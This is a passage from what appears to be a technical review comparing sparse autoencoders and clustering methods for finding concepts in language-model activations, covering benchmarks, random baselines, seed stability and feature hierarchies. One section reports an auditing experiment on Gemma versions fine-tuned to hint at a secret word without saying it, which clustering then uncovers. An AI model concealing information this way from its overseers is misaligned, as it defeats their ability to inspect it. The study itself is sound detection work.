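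The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. This should favour the SAE, but the described latents scored only 0.755. Using labels to choose latents from the same dictionary raised the score to 0.911, so the SAE often had a latent that fit a description better than the one it was written for. The low score seems to be due more to the descriptions than to the dictionary.

It's also doubtful that AxBench measures isolation. At its coarsest threshold, EP had 226 regions for 500 concepts, so at least 274 concepts reused a region already chosen for another. The region means still averaged 0.889. A detector for a broad theme can evidently score well on several narrower concepts, because most texts without a given concept are also outside the broad theme.

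The bag-of-words classifier learns from the labels which words tend to occur in texts with the concept, without using the network's activations. Its score was only 0.006 below EP's. Most of these concepts are therefore easy to detect from vocabulary, and a dictionary could do well on AxBench by finding directions for characteristic words.

### Predicting labels from region counts

SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes classifiers that predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, its news topic or the profession of the person it describes. For EP, Rumbelow represented each text by the share of its tokens in each region, while the comparison classifier used the average activation over the text's tokens. Both classifiers used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

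| Regions | Accuracy relative to the full activations |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

These percentages make the result look better than it is, because guessing already gives an accuracy of about 50%. The classifier on full activations was right 95.9% of the time, and 90.5% of that is about 87%. At that accuracy, the method makes roughly three times as many errors as the classifier on full activations and achieves about 80% of its improvement over guessing. This is still a good result for a method that replaces each token's activation with the number of one of 203 regions, which is less than 8 bits per token.

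A classifier restricted to one element gives better evidence of whether that element isolates a concept. With 203 regions, the best single region reached 64.1% accuracy, and the best single coordinate of the raw activations reached 65.2%. Rumbelow presents this as 98% of the coordinate's accuracy. But researchers turned to SAEs and clustering because single coordinates tend to mix concepts, so matching one is weak evidence of isolation. With 5,129 regions, the best region slightly outperformed the coordinate, at 66.1%.

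EP reconstructed activations poorly, even when Rumbelow kept both the region number and how far each activation extended along its region's representative. With 203 regions, it explained 53% of the variance using means as representatives and 50% using exemplars.

The same dictionary scored 0.28 to 0.29 on RAVEL. The score here is the average of two rates, one for changing the target attribute, such as a city's country, and one for preserving the others. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, so EP's edits scored lower than no edit. They changed the target in only 5–6% of cases and preserved the other attributes in about half.

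The RAVEL results don't rule out clusters in general. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, choosing among centroids alone worked well on the same kind of task, although their models had trained on the benchmark's own examples. Rumbelow used only 203 regions, learned from general text, and with so few, France and Japan are unlikely to have separate regions.

### The strongest token or the average

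AxBench scores for EP depend on the strongest token in a text, while SAEBench averages over all tokens. This difference can matter more than the choice of dictionary. Suppose one token in a text of 100 scores 5 for a concept, and the other tokens' scores vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The strong token raises the average by 0.05, less than the average's standard deviation of 0.1. But the maximum is 5, while a text without the concept typically has a maximum of about 2.5.

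Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for clusters and SAE latents in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They used the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, the text model Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which handles both images and text. Their labelled data included objects in photographs from COCO and Pascal, materials in OpenSurfaces, parts of arguments in student essays, topics in software reviews, and emotions in Reddit comments.

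The comparison used 1,000 k-means clusters of token activations and SAEs that other researchers had already trained. For each labelled concept, it kept the centroid or latent with the highest F1 on validation data. This set-up favours clustering, because the clusters came from the training portions of the datasets being tested, while the SAEs were trained on other data.

The effect of the scoring rule is clearest for directions that Goldberg and colleagues trained with labels. In Llama, scoring by the strongest token instead of the average raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.83 on COCO and from 0.28 to 0.45 on the Reddit emotions. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold. Most of the other tokens labelled with the concept were hard to distinguish from background.

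The same pattern held for the other kinds of concept vector, including clusters, but not for SAE latents. Changing how many of the concept's tokens passed the threshold made little difference to the latents, probably because an SAE already sets weak responses to zero. A comparison based on averages could therefore put clusters at a disadvantage unrelated to the concepts they found. But averaging can't explain all of EP's losses on SAEBench, since classifiers using averaged raw activations were right 95.9% of the time.

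### A judge for the Qwen cluster tree

Another kind of test needs no labelled concepts. The experimenter who built the cluster tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 20 short text excerpts, with one token marked in each excerpt. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one excerpt from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini had to choose the set whose excerpts belonged together, so guessing would be right half the time.

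Over 500 trials, the judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for an SAE with 65,536 latents. Its accuracy for clusters was almost as high at the top level of the tree, which had only 64 clusters, as at the bottom.

A gap of 18 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but the judge saw very different examples from the two methods. For clustering, it saw the 20 tokens closest to the centroid, and for the sparse autoencoder, the 20 tokens that activated the latent most strongly.

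| Dictionary | Average candidates per element | Share shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | 161,000 | 0.01% |
| 2,048 clusters | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 65,536 SAE latents | 39 | 51% |

The judge therefore saw only the very centre of a cluster but about half of a typical latent's activations, including many weak ones. The experimenter suggests that this difference explains the result. To show the judge the top 0.4% of a latent's activations, the same share as for the 2,048 clusters, the experimenter would have needed about 130 times as many activations for the SAE. It would be simpler to draw the examples at random from all members of a cluster and all activations of a latent.

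Even with that correction, the test would measure only whether the examples have something in common. A judge can easily tell a cluster whose 20 excerpts all mark the word "in" from a set of 20 different words, but the cluster may reveal no more about the model than a list of its tokens would. The judge also didn't have to name the shared property, so a high score doesn't mean a person could describe the cluster correctly.

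The same experiment includes two interventions that replace the last token's activation with one in the direction of a centroid, at the same distance from the mean of all activations. In one, the prompt ended with the start of a Java import statement, and the replacement made the model continue with a package in the "org" family instead of the "java" family. In the other, the prompt ended after "was", and a centroid for full stops made the model begin a new sentence.

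These examples are anecdotal, since the experimenter reports no success rate and no comparison with other replacements, such as the activation of a real full stop. They show that a centroid can act like an activation the model might have produced, which is relevant to Rumbelow's concern that averages may be artificial. However, they don't establish that the model treats the cluster as a unit.

### SAEs with random parts

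If these scores measure how well a method has found a network's concepts, random dictionaries should do badly on them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with one part fixed at, or close to, random values. They used three versions:

- A frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change, but its encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
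- A frozen encoder has random encoder directions, while its thresholds and decoder directions are learned.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. To test interpretability, a language model described each of 200 randomly chosen latents, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. The best partly random SAEs scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively on classification with a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL.

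The headline scores for classification and RAVEL come from different versions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents, and for EP with 203 exemplars and the raw coordinates, which Rumbelow tested on the same model and layer.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy, best element | Accuracy, best five | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
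| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| EP | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Raw coordinates | – | 0.65 | 0.78 | – |

No partly random SAE matched the trained one on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on classification but was much worse on RAVEL, and the reverse was true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent classification and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

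The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random and can still learn a good deal about the network's concepts. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the possible perpendicular similarity to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

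The frozen decoder is also misleading because its encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and whether a latent is interpretable or predicts a label depends on when it is active. The frozen encoder is the hardest baseline to dismiss, because random directions largely determine when its latents are active. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training therefore improves interpretability scores much more than the headline comparison suggests.

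The RAVEL comparisons outside layer 12 of Gemma are less informative than they look. At layer 19, trained and partly random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about what an edit with no effect would score, so they matched only because none of them worked. Single-latent classification showed a larger gap between trained and partly random SAEs at layer 19 than at layer 12, with the trained BatchTopK SAE scoring 0.81 and the partly random ones at most 0.76.

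The general warning still holds, because SAEs with random parts often score only a few hundredths lower than fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of this to dictionary size, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a label by chance. If one method beats another by 0.03 on such a score, its lead is no larger than that of a trained SAE over one with random decoder directions. The researcher would need to test a random dictionary of the same size before treating the lead as evidence of better concepts. This test is needed even when a method succeeds on artificial activations. TopK recovered far more of the true directions there than the other SAEs, but its partly random versions were also competitive on Gemma.

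### Controls that clustering still needs

EP's AxBench and SAEBench scores have no equivalent control, and neither does the judge test on the Qwen tree. Rumbelow compares EP with published results for other methods, but not with 5,796 random directions or 5,796 randomly chosen activations. The judge test compares a cluster with a mixture of clusters, so guessing would score 50%, but the test doesn't show how coherent an arbitrary group of neighbouring activations would look.

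EP's exemplars suggest how a random control might score, because they depend on the order of the stream and each is therefore close to an arbitrary choice. Their mean score on AxBench was still between 0.832 and 0.914, depending on the threshold. Randomly chosen activations might do almost as well, in which case most of EP's score would reflect how easy the concepts are to detect. Averages of nearby activations scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the exemplars at every threshold, so averaging does seem to help.

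A suitable control for the judge test would replace each centroid with a random activation and show the judge that activation's 20 nearest neighbours. These would probably have much in common, because nearby activations often share a word or a context. If the judge still did almost as well, its 97% would reflect the similarity of nearby activations in general and would not be a reason to prefer k-means to any other way of dividing them.

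A more demanding control uses a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found interpretable latents even in untrained transformers. Tony Plate's concern about Elman's tree also applies to modern clusters. If clusters from an untrained model look as coherent as those from Qwen, their coherence comes from the text.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues respond to SAEs' poor results on such benchmarks by arguing that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts and less useful for acting on known ones. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe or take a difference of means. On this view, it is unsurprising that those methods beat SAEs on AxBench, and their lead is a poor reason to stop using SAEs for discovery.

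This defence is reasonable, but it also means that EP's lead of 0.026 on a benchmark of known concepts isn't evidence that clusters are better for discovery. Both dictionaries also needed labels to find the right element, and there are no labels for a concept nobody has thought of yet.

A researcher exploring a dictionary has to rely on descriptions instead of labels, so the SAE's score of 0.755 is more relevant to discovery than its 0.911. The lower score measures performance when someone chooses a latent by its description. EP has no comparable score because every AxBench result for it involved a search with labels.

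The random baselines are a harder problem for Peng and colleagues' argument, because interpretability is a measure of discovery. If partly random SAEs also produce latents that people can describe, a readable latent is weak evidence that the network has that concept. The argument is stronger when the goal is to learn about the texts. A latent that helps someone spot a possible pattern in a collection of documents can be useful whether or not the network has the matching concept, provided someone then checks the pattern on new documents.

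Rumbelow also ran an experiment closer to discovery, using 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. For each version, EP grouped activations from 500 conversations, using only the formatting tokens before the model's replies. Without using the secret word, Rumbelow then took as candidates the regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model on the same conversations.

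To interpret a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by similarity to the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one candidate region had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word ranked first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for "rock" and "salt". Chance can't explain the successes. No dictionary had more than 121 regions, so the top four tokens from all its regions covered fewer than 500 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

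Someone who didn't know the secret word would still have to pick the right region from the candidates. They would have found the word in 13 of the 21 cases by checking only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version. Rumbelow also gave the top tokens from the highest-ranked region to a model that was guessing the word. This improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair", where the region's tokens were "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where the model often guessed "banner". The experiment is evidence that clustering can reveal something unknown, but it did not include an SAE, so it does not compare the two methods.

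## Whether each method repeats its own results

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, so agreement between runs of one method is the baseline for judging agreement between methods. Suppose only 30% of an SAE's latents have a close counterpart among the clusters. If a second SAE would also match only 30% of the first SAE's latents, the low figure is little evidence of disagreement between SAEs and clustering.

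Finding the same concept in repeated runs is some evidence that it comes from the network. A latent that appears regardless of the random seed is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But a method can also give the same results for a trivial reason, such as starting from the same point every time.

### Pairing the elements of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Researchers match latents across runs by calculating the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other. The table gives an example with three latents in each run.

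| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Matching each latent in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B assigns B1 to both A1 and A2. Taking the highest similarity first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 at only 0.42, for a total similarity of 1.79. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 2.22. The number of possible pairings grows from 6 for three latents to more than 3.6 million for ten, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the highest total without trying them all.

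Every latent is paired with one from the other run, even if the two are dissimilar, so A3 is paired with B3. Researchers therefore set a similarity threshold, often 0.7, and count only the pairs above it. The two runs share two of their three latents by this rule. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction typically has a similarity to it of about 0.15.

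Published scores differ in strictness. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, even if another latent has the same neighbour. It also reports a smaller share, which counts a latent only if its encoder and decoder directions have the same nearest neighbour.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

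Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied the stricter rule to two SAEs with 32,768 latents for one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. The SAEs started from different random weights but were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

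They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how repeatable they are, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Latents that were active more often tended to reappear, with many exceptions. Latents found in more runs also had better descriptions on average, but a latent with a good description could still fail to reappear. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the second run responded to short fragments of longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this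 pair as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a concept that a person would easily recognise.

Runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at once, and more when training lasted longer. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Other researchers have found the opposite. One suggested explanation is that the studies had different numbers of dead latents.

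Two runs can have low overlap even when they find the same thing. For example, an SAE can describe the circle of weekdays with three latents set 120 degrees apart. If a second run learns the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees, every latent's best match has a similarity of 0.5. None of them meets the threshold for being shared, although both runs describe the circle equally well.

Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that failed to reappear individually were concentrated in lower-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Removing these latents affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing repeatable ones, and many of them responded to rare surface patterns in the text. These results fit the earlier point that reconstruction error doesn't identify a single dictionary.

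Delisle and Tan found the opposite for the 50 top-ranked latents in GPT-2, but several of those latents combined to form a single dominant direction, so both findings could hold in the same SAE.

### Decoder directions tied to the data

One proposed cure for seed dependence uses clustering. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, reasoned that ordinary decoder directions vary between runs partly because they can point anywhere, including where the network produces no activations. They ran k-means on activations from ImageNet photographs to get 32,000 centroids, then required each decoder direction to be

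d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + … + r

Each c is a fixed centroid. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum is a weighted average of the centroids. The last term, r, is a small correction of limited length. Training adjusts the weights and the correction.

The table gives results for DINOv2, a vision model, with dictionaries of 2,000 elements. Stability is the average cosine similarity, over four runs, between dictionary elements matched in the best one-to-one pairing. Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF are versions of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also describes data as sums with non-negative weights.

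| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex-NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Archetypal SAE, with correction | 89% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE appears to combine the accuracy of an SAE with the repeatability of the older methods. Its directions were also much closer to real activations, with an average similarity of 0.94 to the nearest activation, compared with 0.45 for the TopK SAE.

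Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability score mostly reflects how training starts. In the published method, every run initializes its decoder directions to the same centroids, so similar directions after training don't show that training led the runs to the same answer.

In a test on Pythia-160M, the archetypal SAEs started from random weights. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from a direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs that also started from random weights. The constraint therefore seemed to slow agreement between runs. This was a short training run, and the archetypal SAEs might have caught up later, but the result removes the main reason to credit the constraint with the stability.

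Brzozowski and Chung also object to measuring cosine similarity without centring. Pairs of k-means centroids had an average similarity of 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2 before centring, and about zero in both after it. A shared offset of this size raises scores for unrelated directions, but it can't explain a score of 0.93, so the objection about the shared starting point is more serious.

The same two researchers propose a different remedy in *Aligned Training* (2026), which fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. This increased agreement between independently started runs for both ReLU and TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

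Fel and colleagues didn't measure how well k-means repeats its own centroids, but they did test it on images that each combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20. Each method had as many dictionary elements as there were objects in the set, and was scored on how accurately its best element for each object detected that object. K-means scored about 0.77, TopK SAEs 0.81 to 0.83 and archetypal SAEs about 0.95. With 15 objects, an element that never activated would be right 73% of the time, so k-means had learned little about the individual objects, as expected when clustering inputs that carry several concepts.

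### Exemplar Partitioning in five stream orders

Exemplar Partitioning (EP) has no random starting weights, but its regions depend on which activation arrives first. Rumbelow built dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the text in five different orders, at three distance thresholds, and paired the region means with the Hungarian algorithm. A simple formula predicted which regions would reappear:

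D = log₁₀(n × c²)

Here n is the number of activations in the region. The coherence, c, is the length of the average of the region's normalised activations. It is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 1,000 activations and a coherence of 0.8 has a D of 2.8, and one with 20 activations and a coherence of 0.5 has a D of 0.7.

The rank correlation between D and the similarity of matched regions was about 0.68. Depending on the threshold, the average similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 in the fifth of regions with the highest D and 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest fifth. This makes sense, because the mean of many similar activations hardly changes when a few members leave, while a small, scattered region depends heavily on its first member.

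These averages don't show that EP is more repeatable than an SAE. The five runs used the same text collection and had no random weights to vary, and Rumbelow compared region means, which vary less than the exemplars or the boundaries. The averages also don't show how many regions would pass the 0.7 threshold, and there is no control showing how similar the best-matched regions would be if both dictionaries used randomly chosen activations.

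Rumbelow presents the formula as an advantage over SAEs because a researcher can calculate D from a single run and set aside the regions least likely to reappear. For SAEs, how often a latent is active is a similar but rougher guide to which latents are least likely to reappear. D is still a convenient filter and would be worth applying before matching EP regions to latents.

### Larger dictionaries

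Changing the size of a dictionary is a harder test than changing the seed, because nobody knows the right size. In k-means, the average cluster must shrink as the number of clusters grows. With 90 million activations, the average cluster has about 176,000 members when there are 512 clusters and about 690 when there are 131,072.

Increasing the number of clusters doesn't always subdivide the old ones. For points spread evenly along a line, the best two clusters meet in the middle, but the best three have boundaries at one third and two thirds, so the middle cluster contains points from both of the original clusters. A tree built by splitting or merging clusters avoids this, and its upper levels preserve the broad groups.

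An SAE can add narrow latents while keeping broad ones, because several latents can be active on one input. Yet in larger SAEs, broad latents are often split or absorbed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that much of this is temporary, and that broad latents return if the SAE grows further.

Their theory starts from the model behind SAEs, in which every activation is a sum of at most K concept directions, called atoms. They prove that if the atoms combine freely and vary in strength, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

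This answers part of the earlier objection about French contracts. A single direction for French legal text replaced two latents only because "French" and "legal text" always had equal strength. If one can be twice as strong as the other in a contract, the combined direction needs a second latent to correct it, so the description still uses two latents. But the proof requires exact descriptions, and real SAEs always leave some error.

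### The recovery principle

In practice, a dictionary may have room for only m of the atoms. The recovery principle says that a sufficiently accurate dictionary of this size still contains the most common ones. It guarantees recovery of atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + pₘ₊₃ + …)

where p is the share of inputs that contain an atom, with the atoms ordered from most to least common, and C is a constant. The sum covers every atom for which the dictionary has no room. As m grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee covers more atoms.

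The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank and C is 1, the theorem ensures only that a dictionary of 4,096 elements includes about the 64 most common atoms. It also assumes that the SAE has the right number of active latents and that training gets close to the best possible loss. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments showed that training can miss most of the true directions even with the correct settings, although when frequencies varied, the directions it found were mainly the common ones.

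To test the principle, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They used two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector. They call a latent persistent if its decoder direction has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. Their matching maximises the number of pairs that pass this threshold, rather than total similarity.

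About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents were persistent, in both models. For Gemini, SAEs of three sizes were also retrained with a different seed.

| Latents | Matched after retraining with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 55% | 48% |

At 32,768 latents, changing only the seed loses almost as many matches as moving to larger dictionaries. At 512, changing the seed makes little difference, but enlarging the dictionary changes about 40% of the directions, so the smallest SAE seems to contain many mixtures that break up in larger ones. These results support the prediction that common directions survive, and confirm that large SAEs depend heavily on the seed. At sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, frequent latents were also much more likely to persist.

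SAEs trained on different collections of text also learned many of the same directions. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

### A broad latent that disappears and returns

The latent for words that start with "a" is an example of how a concept can reappear. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best "a" latent in SAEs for Gemini.

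| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of their words in place of the general "a" latent. Each combined the general "a" direction with a component for its own second letter. In the largest SAE, the general latent again covered nearly all the words, and the narrow latents were also present.

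Peng and colleagues explain this with one parent concept and two child concepts, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent available, the SAE learns a rough "pet" latent. With two, it does best with one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can represent each concept separately.

The larger SAEs had bigger dictionaries but could also use more latents at once, 128 instead of 32. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 too, so the main cause may be too few active latents. This would also explain part of the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in larger and sparser SAEs, but embeddings of whole texts may differ from the activations of a language model's inner layers.

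The paper includes k-means on the same embeddings, with 512 to 131,072 clusters. As the number of clusters grew, they tended to be smaller. The larger SAEs kept roughly as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. For this comparison, a latent counted as present only when its strength exceeded the median of all positive strengths in its SAE.

Part of the contrast arises because the shares of all clusters must add up to 1, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They compared only how common the elements were. They didn't match clusters with latents. They also didn't match centroids between sizes, so the result doesn't show whether common clusters persist. It does show that one flat k-means dictionary can't offer many broad and many narrow groups over the same inputs, which a cluster tree can do.

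### Parents and children in SAEs

If large SAEs keep both broad and narrow latents, the broad latent should usually be active when the narrow one is. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including some that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. But their search would miss a broad latent that absorption had kept from activating with the narrow one, so the number of pairs can't show that absorption is rare.

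*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter requirements and tests SAEs for vision models against them. A parent should be active whenever its child is, it should usually be at least as strong as the child, and its strength should rise with the child's. Suppose "tennis" has strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three images where "tennis racket" has strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The parent is active in all three images, but it is stronger than the child in only two, and it weakens as the child strengthens.

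They call this pattern soft absorption. The latents were generally a reasonable basis for a hierarchy, but soft absorption and the complete silencing of a parent both systematically damaged the hierarchies in the SAEs they examined, including SAEs designed to learn a hierarchy.

Reconstruction error can't rule out soft absorption. Suppose an activation contains 1 unit of the "tennis" direction and 0.6 units of the "racket" direction. An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with the tennis latent at a strength of only 0.7 if the racket latent's direction is "racket" plus half of "tennis". At a strength of 0.6, the racket latent then supplies the other 0.3 units of "tennis". The same two latents are active as when each represents only its own concept.

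Peng and colleagues exclude this in their theorem by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. With 0.2 units of "tennis" and 1 of "racket", the altered racket latent would supply 0.5 units of "tennis", so the parent would need a negative strength, which an SAE doesn't allow. If a network's own parents are always at least as strong as their children, as Grandien and colleagues would like the latents to be, this argument no longer applies. Two runs could then produce latents that are active on the same inputs but differ in the parent's strength and the child's direction, and comparing decoder directions could miss the match.

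## Whether the two methods find the same concepts

Two large SAEs trained on the same activations may share fewer than half of their latents, so an SAE and a clustering are unlikely to match completely. A match is also harder to define between an SAE and a clustering than between two SAEs, because a cluster either contains an input or doesn't, while a latent has an activation value for every input.

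### Four senses of agreement

A cluster and a latent agree in direction if the centroid and the decoder direction have a high cosine similarity. They agree in activating inputs if the latent is active on mostly the same tokens that the cluster contains. Peng and colleagues use versions of both criteria in their theory of atomic features, and their version for inputs allows a threshold that excludes a latent's weak activations. A cluster and a latent agree in label if a person or a language model would describe them the same way. Coverage compares whole dictionaries and is the share of one dictionary's elements that have a match in the other.

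These measures can give different answers for the same latent and cluster. In the earlier example with two colours and two languages, colours have strength 3 and languages have strength 1. If an SAE has one latent each for red, blue, French and English, and k-means has one cluster for each pair of colour and language, the red French cluster compares with two of the latents as shown in the table. Precision and recall are calculated using the latent's active inputs as the labelled concept.

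| Latent | Cosine with the centroid | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| French | 0.32 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The cluster agrees equally well with both latents when compared by the inputs that activate them, but when compared by direction it agrees with red and hardly at all with French. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, every cluster has a matching latent but only two of the four latents have a matching cluster, so the proportion matched depends on whether one starts from the clusters or the latents. It also depends on preprocessing, since subtracting the mean activation from the centroids lowers the cosine with red to 0.67 and leaves no matches between clusters and latents.

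A difference in size can also make F1 low, even when one set contains the other. Suppose a cluster contains 100 tokens of the word "in" from medical texts, and a latent is active on 1,000 tokens of "in", including all of those. Precision is 1, recall is 0.1 and F1 is only 0.18, although both track the same word. F1 can exceed 0.5 only if the larger set is less than three times the size of the smaller one.

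Comparing labels is a looser test, and sometimes too loose. Someone who saw a few examples of each element might describe both as "the word 'in'", which is fair here. But they might also give that description to two clusters with no tokens in common.

### Exemplar Partitioning and Gemma Scope

The most direct comparison inside a language model is Rumbelow's, between EP regions and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, both for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each region, Rumbelow ranked 300,000 to 500,000 token activations by their similarity to the region's representative and kept the top 100. Each latent's list contains the tokens that activated it most strongly, again up to 100. The score for a region and a latent is

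F1 = 2 × tokens on both lists / (length of one list + length of the other)

When both lists contain 100 tokens, the score is the share of tokens they have in common. Limiting the lists to 100 reduces the size problem. The medical cluster and the latent for "in" could now score anything from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the medical tokens are among those that activate the latent most strongly.

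The table gives the results with region means as representatives. A strong match is a score above 0.5, and latents were eligible if they were active on at least 20 tokens.

| Regions | Mean score of a region's best match | Regions with a strong match | Eligible latents with a strong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.335 | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 1,193 | 0.311 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 0.300 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
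| 20,295 | 0.295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

With 203 regions, the average region shares about a third of its top tokens with its best latent, and roughly one in five has a strong match. Using exemplars instead of means gave almost the same result here (0.340 and 18.2%) but did worse in the larger dictionaries. The highest score for any pair was 0.98, so a few regions and latents have almost identical token rankings.

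The share of latents with a match is bound to be small when there are only 203 regions for about 14,000 eligible latents. It is more surprising that the share reaches only 6.7% when there are more regions than latents. The scoring partly explains the low share. A latent that is active on 30 tokens is eligible, but it can have at most 30 tokens in common with a region's list of 100. Its F1 is then at most 0.46, which is too low for a strong match.

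In the largest dictionary, the lists also have little to do with which tokens belong to each region. With 20,295 regions, the average region would contain only 15 to 25 of the scored tokens, so most of a typical list of 100 must come from other regions. About 2,200 regions have a strong match, but only 1,091 latents do, so some latents match several regions. Each of those regions' lists must contain more than half of the latent's tokens, so the lists overlap, even though regions never do. As Rumbelow points out, the test compares how directions rank tokens, and low scores don't establish that either method misses concepts found by the other.

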